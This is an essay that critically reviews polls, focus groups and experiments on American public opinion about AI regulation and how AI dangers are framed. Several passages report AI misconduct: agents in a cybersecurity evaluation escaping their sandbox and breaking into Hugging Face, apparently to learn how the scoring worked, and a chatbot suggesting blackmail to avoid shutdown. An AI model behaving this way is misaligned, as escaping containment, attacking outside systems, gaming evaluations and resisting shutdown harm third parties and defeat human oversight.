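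The three pairwise choices between standards, a ban and no regulation contain no counterargument, although the AI Policy Institute describes these questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". The description of standards mentions bioweapons and loss of control but not slower innovation, red tape or China. Respondents had also just answered more than a dozen questions about safety reviews, dangerous models and off switches. A fairer description of the unregulated option would probably have raised its support above 8%, but it is less likely to have changed the order, since standards led by 70 points. In January 2026 the AI Policy Institute had found almost the same preference in states with competitive Senate races, where 81% chose guardrails and 6% chose no regulation.

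The institute is also too quick to call partisan differences negligible. Its report puts the widest gap at 11 points, on export controls, but its own toplines show a 17-point gap, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans choosing a ban over no regulation. The margin of error on a difference between the parties is about ten points, so the 17-point gap is probably real, while the five-point gap on standards over no regulation could easily be chance.

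Even so, AI divides the parties less than regulation usually does. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a survey of 2,257 likely voters on what worried them more about regulating AI and about regulating business in general. On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the same worry. On business in general, 61% of Republicans chose a worry that only 27% of Democrats shared. TIME reported before the 2024 election that voters seemed less polarised on AI than on other issues.

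### State laws

Preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on AI, is the least popular policy in these polls. The AI Policy Institute asked likely voters which of three positions came closest to their own. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, a view held by 20% of Republicans and 16% of Democrats. Another 20% would let states set their own rules, and 50% would let them do so only until Congress passes federal legislation. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank concerned with marriage and children, found that Americans opposed adding preemption to the annual defence bill by three to one. The institute's earlier poll, on chatbot safety and industry subsidies, is weaker evidence because its answer options were lopsided.

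The AI Policy Institute adds the 50% to the 20% and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. It is equally valid to add the 50% to the 16% and conclude that two thirds would accept a single national rulebook once Congress has written one. The answers show that voters don't want state laws removed without a replacement, but not how they would respond to a bill that replaced those laws with strict federal testing, or to one that replaced them with weak federal rules. Much of the argument in Congress is about such bargains, and the question's phrase "until Congress passes federal legislation" could describe any of them.

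### Questions that name a cost

Quinnipiac's 86% is less striking than it looks, because the drawback its question mentions, slower development, isn't much of a drawback to the majority who think AI is moving too fast. Some of them may have heard it as a benefit. Gallup also reports that Americans prefer rules for safety and security even if development slows. Slower development is hardly a sacrifice for people who distrust AI, and in Gallup's data, 30% of those who favour such rules trust AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who want to develop AI as quickly as possible.

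A better test is to weigh caution against something people want. Three pollsters have done this with American leadership in AI, and their results differ. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. Napolitan News (2026) reports a much closer result from March. Asked which was the bigger risk, 43% of registered voters chose letting companies develop AI with limited government regulation, 33% chose strict regulations that might allow countries like China to take the lead, and 23% were unsure.

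The wording probably explains most of the difference. "Safely", "responsibly" and "careful" describe aims that everyone shares, and neither of the first two questions mentions government. The March poll question offers strict government regulation as one option and states that regulation could cause the loss of leadership. That is closer to the argument voters would hear if a bill came to a vote. The ten-point lead is therefore a better guide to a contested campaign than the fifty-point one, though opponents of regulation would still start from behind.

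Offering voters an alternative can also bring out party differences, as polls on international cooperation show. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 55% of likely voters supported working with other countries on shared safety standards after reading arguments for and against, and 26% opposed it. Democrats were six points more supportive than Republicans. In May 2026 Fox News instead asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. They split 51% to 49%, with six in ten Democrats for coordination and six in ten Republicans for independence. Many Republicans apparently accept shared standards but prefer acting independently when given the choice.

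All the downsides in these questions fall on companies or the country as a whole. Respondents did not have to weigh safety rules against higher prices, a later cancer treatment or losing access to a chatbot they use every day. The polls are therefore weak evidence of how support would hold up against a campaign that emphasized personal downsides like these.

### Advocacy polls and loaded questions

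Many of these figures come from groups that want stricter rules, but pollsters with no stake in the issue often get similar results. Navigator Research, a polling project that advises progressives on messages, found that 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. Also in October 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats favoured stricter regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). Quinnipiac's figure on safety standards is higher than any advocacy group's. The AI Policy Institute reports that when it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, the results were close to its own, though it chose which questions to repeat.

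Sponsorship seems to matter less than the options a pollster offers. Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, asked people to choose between two approaches to AI. One was to help American workers, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The other was to give incentives to American technology companies, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Most people chose to help workers. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, calls this a false choice because it implies that workers can gain only at the companies' expense and leaves out evidence that more productive technology raises living standards.

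ITIF is right about this question. The option that helps workers hurts technology companies, which few respondents trust, while the option that helps companies puts people out of work and offers nothing that would appeal to an ordinary person. A fairer version might have mentioned cheaper goods or new kinds of work. The question is also poor guidance for the Democrats it was meant to help, since no Republican candidate will campaign on eliminating jobs.

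The direction of Blue Rose's result is more believable than its size. In the AP-NORC poll, whose question didn't mention company profits, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to protect workers in its approach to AI. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 61% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure economic stability and 68% for public safety. So there is broad support for protecting workers, but Blue Rose's question can't show how much people would give up for it.

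ITIF also objects that Blue Rose emphasized the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and played down a near-even split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. The choice of headline was selective, but the two results do not conflict, since a person can be hopeful about AI in general and still fear a superintelligent one. Another objection concerns an advertisement in the survey which claimed that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis. If ITIF is right, a strong reaction to the advertisement shows how voters respond to an alarming falsehood, and a campaign could not honestly run the advertisement.

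### Whether people trust the government to enforce the rules

Many people who want rules for AI doubt that the government can apply them well. Fox News found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has barely changed since 2023. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports less distrust, with 44% trusting the United States at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively and 47% having little or no trust. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with it.

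If 86% support independent standards and 63% lack faith in federal regulation, at least 49% must hold both views. The published results do not report the actual overlap, and this minimum is only a rough estimate because the figures come from polls taken at different times, one of all adults and the other of registered voters.

People can distrust the government to regulate AI and still want it regulated. Some may think officials are too incompetent to do it, and others may think they are too friendly to the industry, which is a good reason to want stricter laws. Many voters fault the government for doing too little. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters thought the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Despite doubts about the government, voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred government-led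 standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

Navigator Research asked people to pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, while AI companies and an international organisation got 21% each. Another 17% trusted none of these. The word "independent" may therefore explain some of the support for Quinnipiac's standards. Pollsters could test this by describing the same testing law to everyone and randomly varying who does the testing.

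## Message tests without a control group

Most voters already say they want stricter rules for AI, so campaigners are looking for descriptions of AI's dangers that would get people to act on that view. Several groups have tested such descriptions by showing people competing messages and recording which they prefer.

### The Seismic Foundation's ranking

AI safety campaigners often cite the MaxDiff test by Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans focused on AI safety. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 respondents from five online panels took the test. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

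Jobs came first and children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents tended to reject messages from the other three themes, and existential risk had the lowest average score. The researchers also report some differences between groups:

| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | Ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes |
| Aged 25–34 | Responded most strongly to inequality |
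| Aged 35–44 | Paid more attention to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over | Responded most strongly to children and jobs |
| Trump voters and the oldest respondents | Were the main audience for weapons of mass destruction |
| Women | Favoured messages about children more than men did |
| People without children | Still ranked children second |

The paper's abstract overstates the main finding. It describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the results put it last or second to last in most groups and fourth among adults aged 18 to 24. The result for that age group may be a fluke, since a sample of this size would include only about 125 of them. The order for the whole sample is more reliable. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a forum post by a climate communicator, repeats the claim that extinction messages did worst in every demographic group.

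### How MaxDiff scores work

The 15 sets of four make 60 places for 18 messages. Each respondent therefore saw each message about 3.3 times, and across the whole sample each message appeared about 3,543 times. The simplest way to score a message is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as most compelling} - \text{times picked as least compelling}}{\text{times it appeared}}$$

A message scores +1 if everyone always picks it as most compelling and −1 if everyone always picks it as least compelling. If people chose at random, they would pick each message as most compelling a quarter of the time and as least compelling just as often, so every message would score zero. The numbers below are invented to show the calculation.

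| Message | Appearances | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3,543 | 1,240 | 531 | +0.20 |
| Inequality | 3,543 | 850 | 956 | −0.03 |
| Extinction | 3,543 | 620 | 1,329 | −0.20 |

Every question adds one "most" and one "least", so the scores of all 18 messages average zero however good or bad the messages are. A negative score therefore shows only that people liked a message less than the others, not that it put them off.

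The scores also depend more on how consistently people prefer one message to another than on how much they prefer it. If everyone found one message only slightly less compelling than the other 17, they would still pick it as least compelling every time it appeared, and it would score −1.

This helps explain why MaxDiff separates themes that get similar results in ordinary polls. In Seismic's June 2025 survey of five countries, 60% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing various polls, also put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%. People who are about equally likely to express each concern can still clearly favour one when they have to choose.

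With only three messages per theme, one weak message can pull down the average. This happened with mental health, where respondents disliked the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average score was zero, because people picked the other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. The researchers acknowledge that they tested few of the many possible messages. Better writing might have raised the extinction theme's score too, though the researchers found that theme mattered more than style.

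The ranking also depends on which themes are on the list. Jobs and children ranked above the four other themes in the Seismic test, but might have ranked below themes it left out. In the same month, Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research and tools, asked 403 people to rate 16 concerns about AI. It reported that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control rated well above the others, which were close together. None of those three was a theme in the Seismic test. Neither study included the local effects of data centres, which have since become a major source of opposition to the industry.

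### Why the most compelling message may not persuade

People can find a message compelling because they already agree with it. Suppose Marcus lost his call-centre job to a chatbot and has wanted stricter AI laws ever since. He picks the jobs message every time he sees it, but it has not changed his mind. His sister has never thought about whether people could lose control of AI. She ranks the message about it last because it sounds far-fetched, yet it leaves her a little more worried. MaxDiff would count both their answers in favour of the jobs message, although only the loss-of-control message changed anyone's opinion.

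Trippenbach and colleagues were more interested in action, such as signing a petition, than in opinion, but their focus groups cast doubt on whether jobs, the winning theme, would move people to act. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues still say that jobs and children have the most potential to mobilise people. The evidence for children is somewhat better, because all three messages on that theme did about equally well and focus group participants kept bringing up teenagers who had died after using chatbots.

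A message test also doesn't measure whether people would notice a message on their own, since researchers pay respondents to read every one. Frightening messages may attract more attention online. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes a video by the YouTuber Drew Spartz about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and then it got 10 million views. Views don't measure persuasion, but a video can only persuade people who open it. AI safety groups have continued to pay for videos about extinction, despite Seismic's findings.

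### Three explanations for extinction's low score

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages fail.

- Mortality avoidance. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world. On this account, people dismiss a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" because it frightens them.
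- Exponential growth bias. People underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. A scenario in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still, therefore feels unrealistic, and the need for rules seems less urgent.
- The self-reference effect. People remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives. Most parents can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

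The researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these operates in the case of AI. They inferred all three from research on other subjects, and their MaxDiff test could not distinguish between them.

The results fit mortality avoidance poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern death on a huge scale, yet they came third. Focus group participants repeatedly mentioned the deaths of teenagers, which are also reminders of mortality. Exponential growth bias could explain why people doubt a detailed forecast, but a one-sentence warning doesn't require anyone to work out a growth rate.

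Self-reference explains the results better, since the two top themes are the closest to ordinary life. It less easily explains the result for weapons of mass destruction, which few Americans have experienced. The researchers address a similar problem in a footnote about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with influencing public opinion. They argue that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the Second World War.

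That reply suggests a simpler explanation: people find nuclear war more believable because nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities. Polls support this, as only about a quarter of voters think AI is likely to make humanity extinct. Evidence that AI can escape human control should make extinction messages more effective if disbelief is the main obstacle, but it might make people more defensive if the main obstacle is that they avoid thinking about death.

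### From everyday harms to catastrophic risk

Seismic's researchers believe that the existential risks are real, and propose an indirect way to reduce them. In their plan, messages about jobs and children would make AI a more important issue to voters, and politicians would then face demands from several groups at once. To satisfy these groups, politicians would pass laws requiring safety tests before release and independent audits, establishing legal liability for harm, and protecting whistleblowers. The same laws could later help prevent catastrophes.

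The researchers compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy gradually became a single cause. They describe the comparison as a guide to thinking, not a prediction. They say the plan could fail if governments stop at superficial measures, such as age limits on chatbots, or if the industry convinces people that the whole campaign is a moral panic.

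The last step is the weakest, because a safety test written in response to chatbot suicides would check how a model talks to a distressed teenager, but not necessarily whether it could resist being shut down or help someone make a biological weapon. A regulator with the power to demand one kind of test might find it easier to add the others, but campaigners would still have to persuade it that they were needed. That would mean making the argument about catastrophic risk that they had put off, though perhaps to fewer people.

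*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur, cites a British precedent. After the death of Molly Russell, a schoolgirl who had seen harmful material on Instagram, public anger contributed to an Online Safety Act that covers far more than such material. The government later extended the law to AI chatbots. The case shows that a particular tragedy can lead to a broad law, but this law is still about harm to people who use online services, so extending it to chatbots was a much smaller step than extending it to loss of control over AI would be.

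The post's evidence about action is weaker. It compares the 300 people at the largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, with the more than 1,800 signatures on a small-town petition that stopped a data centre in Pennsylvania. But signing a petition takes much less time than going to a protest, and the petitioners, unlike the protesters, had a local decision to influence. Either difference could explain the numbers even if the framing had no effect.

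### The Engagious dial tests

The research firm Engagious also tested a script that began with everyday harms, but this one went on to warn of catastrophe. It held separate focus groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July 2026, and again on 13 and 20 August. The dial ratings show which sentences participants responded to well or badly, and the discussions afterwards help to explain why.

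By the second round, the script had four parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Current problems | Jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy |
| Emerging problems | The Hugging Face incident |
| Future problems | People using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and AI itself becoming a threat |
| Government action | Federal safety tests, incident reports, a "kill switch", stricter controls on chip exports, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more local say over data centres |

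In July, the case for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Engagious doesn't explain the difference. Both groups had reason to suspect a sales pitch, or to wonder why anyone would keep building a product he thought might kill everyone, though these doubts may have mattered more to conservatives.

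Between the two rounds, the details of a real incident became public. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the scoring worked.

Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident as an example of catastrophic risk. The risk had sounded like speculation in July, but Engagious reports that both conservatives and liberals now found it plausible. Most participants had not heard of the incident before, and many were horrified.

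The incident is a likely cause of the change, but Engagious altered at least three other things at the same time, any of which could have made the audience more receptive. It removed the executives, whom conservatives may have distrusted. It acknowledged in the new script that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made sceptics less defensive because they were already thinking it. It also replaced the claim that AI is making people "dumber", which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising.

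Focus groups are also small, and one horrified participant can influence the others. Engagious's published findings give no group sizes or dial scores, so readers can't tell how big the "sizable" effect was. The findings don't name a sponsor either.

Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films such as *The Terminator* make AI takeover seem like fantasy, and the discussions do provide some evidence on this. In August, participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films and programmes after hearing about Hugging Face, and the firm thinks these gave them a familiar reference point. Perhaps a film makes a risk seem silly only until people know of a real example, and then helps them picture it.

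How campaigners describe the incident will matter as more people learn about it. The newsletter The Impact told readers that the models "went rogue" to steal the answers to a test. That is a better story than METR's account, but opponents could easily correct a campaign that used it.

Engagious also played a script in favour of rapid AI development. Participants did not believe its promises about health, food and the economy, or its claim that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. This is weak evidence that the industry's case is unpopular, because Engagious chose the arguments and may have picked ones that were easy to dislike. Some conservative men raised a different argument that the industry often uses, that China would not restrain itself if America did.

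### Statements by real advocates

Researchers can avoid writing a weak argument for the other side by quoting that side directly. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, a survey for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 voters statements from five public figures, in random order and without the names.

| Source of the statement | Main point | Agreed |
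|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and serves a powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, AI adviser to President Trump | America must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

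Toscano and Stone conclude that calls for careful stewardship, or even condemnation, appeal to voters more than praise of AI does. The ranking only partly supports this, because people had to accept more to agree with some statements than with others. The pope's call for moral discernment is hard to object to, and a supporter of rapid development could agree with it without changing their position. Agreeing with Hawley's statement means accepting an accusation, and it led Altman's by only six points.

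The industry's case also did better here than in the dial tests. Altman had a balance of 20 points in his favour, with only 18% disagreeing, and Sacks had a balance of 14 points. Andreessen's claim split voters almost evenly, with 31% against. So promises of scientific progress can appeal to people in a real advocate's words, even if grander claims do not.

The campaign behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* got a far more lopsided result when it asked voters to choose between two visions of AI. The first kept humans in charge, protected children and privacy, prevented concentration of power and held companies responsible for harm. The second moved fast, avoided "heavy rules" and let markets decide. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%. Sacks argues for something close to the second vision, yet 35% of people agreed with him when they read his own words. The formats differ, because people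 could agree with both Sacks and the pope but had to choose between the two visions. Even so, part of the campaign's 70-point lead probably came from putting so many attractive promises into one option.

The sample has limits too. In addition to a national sample, Toscano and Stone drew many respondents from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan to study states with important elections or existing AI laws. The institute opposes preemption, though some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry.

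None of the five statements mentions extinction, so they can't show how it compares with jobs or children. Another question in the survey comes closer. It asked whether companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations:

| What the AI did | Supported penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
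| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Voters were as willing to punish a company for a rogue AI as for the death of a teenager. This is consistent with Seismic's ranking, because voters were not asked which was more likely or more worrying. It suggests that people take loss of control seriously when asked to suppose that it has happened and caused damage they can picture.

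### Before and after a talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports what attendees thought before and after a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. They heard about extinction for about an hour, whereas a MaxDiff test covers it in a sentence or two. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

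The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, the median rose from 50% to 70%. The median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next, so the mean, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, is a better measure of the change. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, while 29 chose a higher range and six chose a lower one.

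Newcomers moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The figures for experts come from only two people who changed their answers, so they show very little. The pattern among the others is more convincing, and makes sense if newcomers had not yet heard the arguments. None of the 15 people who knew only a little became less worried, which is also some evidence against the idea that people reject any message about their own deaths.

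People who go to an evening talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably willing to engage with the subject. The audience's average estimate was already about 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 16% for AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The share who agreed with the extinction statement rose from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards. People may also have felt they should report more concern after an hour-long talk, although the survey was anonymous.

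Missing answers are another problem. About 180 people attended, and 40 of the 129 who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If those 40 had kept their original views, the mean increase would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4, and smaller still if some had become less worried. The survey also does not show whether the change lasted.

Even with these faults, asking the same question twice is better than asking people whether they have changed their minds. Wilson, who advocates public outreach on AI risk, used the second approach in a pilot study of 100 people, including 20 friends and relatives. Each read one of four short texts: a summary of experts' warnings, an explanation of how AI can pursue goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story about gradual loss of control. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risk. At Harvard,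 only 33% gave a higher estimate after an hour. The audiences were too different for an exact comparison, but asking "did this make you more concerned?" encourages people to say yes.

No group in the study went without a text, so nobody knows how many people would have reported more concern after reading about something else, though Wilson calls the finding definitive. The study also found no statistically significant difference between the four texts. The story about gradual loss of control had the highest average, which makes it a reasonable candidate for a larger test.

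### Whether to begin with present harms

Engagious recommends starting with present harms, then describing a real incident before turning to future catastrophe. This could reconcile most of the results. Seismic's respondents saw short messages about extinction nine months before the Hugging Face incident, so they had little reason to believe them. Soares had an hour to make his case to an audience that was already interested. The August focus groups had less time and were not already interested, but they had a recent example. Messages seem to have done better when people had a reason to find the danger plausible.

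The evidence is better for the middle step, the incident, than for the first, the present harms. Engagious had already planned to start with present harms in July, hoping this would make the warnings that followed more credible, but conservatives still rejected those warnings. Talking about jobs and children first was therefore not enough. It may not have been necessary either, because no group heard about the incident without the present harms, and the incident alone might have had the same effect.

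Researchers could test Engagious' sequence by randomly assigning people to hear one of four scripts or nothing. Each script would end with the same warning about catastrophe, but would begin with present harms, the incident, both or neither. If opening with the incident alone worked as well as opening with both, campaigners could drop the present harms to save time in a 30-second advertisement. Controlled studies have compared some of the same framings, but the sequence remains a plausible guess.

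The sequence may also be unnecessary for some goals. In July, after hearing about jobs, children and data centres, participants supported all six policies in the script, including safety tests and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. Belief in catastrophe would matter more for a policy that makes little sense without it, such as a ban on building more powerful AI, but Engagious did not test such a policy.

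## Randomised experiments on how AI risk is described

Unlike rankings and dial tests, randomised experiments can show whether a description of AI's dangers changes people's minds. Academics and one non-profit have run them on messages about extinction, job losses, bias and AI's use of electricity. Where the results allow a comparison, the messages changed people's beliefs about AI more than their support for laws. In one experiment that counted signatures on real petitions, few people signed.

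### Extinction headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments on extinction framing in the first half of 2024. They recruited participants through the online panel Prolific and balanced the samples by ideology and gender. People in the treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the writing would be no more sensational for one group than for another.

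| Study | Date | Participants | What people rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Capability |
| 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Likelihood and impact |
| 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Capability, likelihood and impact |

The researchers use "capability" to mean a five-point rating of how likely AI is to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Extinction headlines raised this rating for existential dangers by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. An average rise of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of readers moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating.

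The effect looks weaker on a longer scale. Study 3 also included a ten-point version of the question, on which the rise was 0.31 points. That is about 3% of the scale's range, compared with 6% on the five-point version.

The ten-point result is also less certain. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies before collecting their data. At the 5% threshold, that many tests would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore also report p-values adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-value is 0.01 for the five-point scale and 0.25 for the ten-point scale.

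The researchers also measured support for AI policies and the signing of a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article gives no results for either. The best-known experiment on extinction messages is therefore little help to campaigners who want to know whether such messages build support for regulation. The data are public, so other researchers could use them to study that question.

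### The distraction hypothesis

Critics of extinction framing argue that it distracts people from the harms AI already causes, and some add that the distraction suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 editorial in *Nature* headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses. The experiments tested this directly:

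| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, Study 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, Study 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, Study 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, Study 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, Study 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, Study 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, Study 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

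Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in how serious people in Study 2 thought the immediate harms would be. Study 3, which was larger, found a slight rise instead. The unadjusted p-value for that rise implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely.

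This is good evidence against distraction in individual readers, but critics can also mean that extinction crowds out other subjects on newspaper front pages and in legislatures, where time is limited. That could happen even if no reader's concern about those subjects changes. The ratings can't measure this competition, because people could give every danger a high score.

A message about AI's present harms can also make people more pessimistic about AI in general. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, its environmental harms or nothing. The text on harms discussed electricity use and carbon emissions, yet its readers became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, on a scale from −100 to 100. Worry about one effect of AI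 seems more likely to increase worry about others than to replace it.

Some ways of talking about present harms do reduce fear of catastrophe, though. The FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that advises advocates on communication, wants people to pay more attention to bias in AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and lacks human awareness. In interviews and focus groups, this definition reassured people who had said that AI might one day take over. The institute sees this as an advantage because it moves the conversation away from "unrealized dystopian concerns".

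A campaigner worried about extinction would see this as a drawback. The reassurance may also be misplaced, since a system doesn't need to be conscious to escape human control, and "finding patterns" poorly describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The evidence for the definition is weaker than the size of the project suggests. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports 8,255 participants, but that figure includes interviews, focus groups and a pilot survey. The three randomised experiments had 7,867 participants and ran from July 2022 to March 2023, before the extinction statement made the news. In the pilot, 250 people each read one of five definitions, and 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. All five definitions mentioned processing large amounts of data, and the pilot had no control group that read no definition.

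The institute's experiments had control groups, and their policy questions included a warning that some policies might raise taxes, a cost that most polls leave out. But the experiments tested many messages at once. The second divided 2,931 people among 12 texts and a control group, or about 225 per group. The texts appealed to fairness, rights, justice or shared responsibility, and most mentioned harm to Black, Brown and low-income communities. Testing 12 texts on five sets of questions produces 60 comparisons, and about three would pass the institute's 5% threshold by chance even if none of the texts had any effect.

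### Fear, hope and support for regulation

The best evidence that extinction messages can raise support for regulation comes from *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Its experiment divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles warned that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe because people misused it or lost control of it. One concentrated on the dangers, another on promising ways to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

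The fearful article raised people's sense of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk as extremely low.

Johanna then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support. Average support was highest with the hopeful article, but the differences among the three could easily be due to chance. The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. The hopeful and fearful articles also slightly increased people's stated intention to read or talk more about AI risk.

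One explanation is that people support regulation when they think it would work, while a pause appeals mainly to people who are frightened. Johanna's analysis fits this explanation, since readers who expected regulation to be effective and found the article credible were more supportive. But the experiment randomised the articles, not these opinions, so people who already favoured regulation may have rated it as effective for that reason. Each tone also had only one article, so another difference between the texts could have produced the results. Johanna advises caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses.

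Despite these doubts, the result is useful to campaigners. Describing a remedy after the danger did not seem to lower support for regulation and may have made the warning more believable.

A single sentence about extinction may be too little to change opinion. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 adults from a probability-based panel in March 2020. Some read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", some read that it could solve many of the world's problems, some read both, and a control group read neither. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.41 after the warning and 2.50 in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Support averaged 2.59 after the optimistic sentence, which was significantly higher than after the warning but not significantly higher than in the control group.

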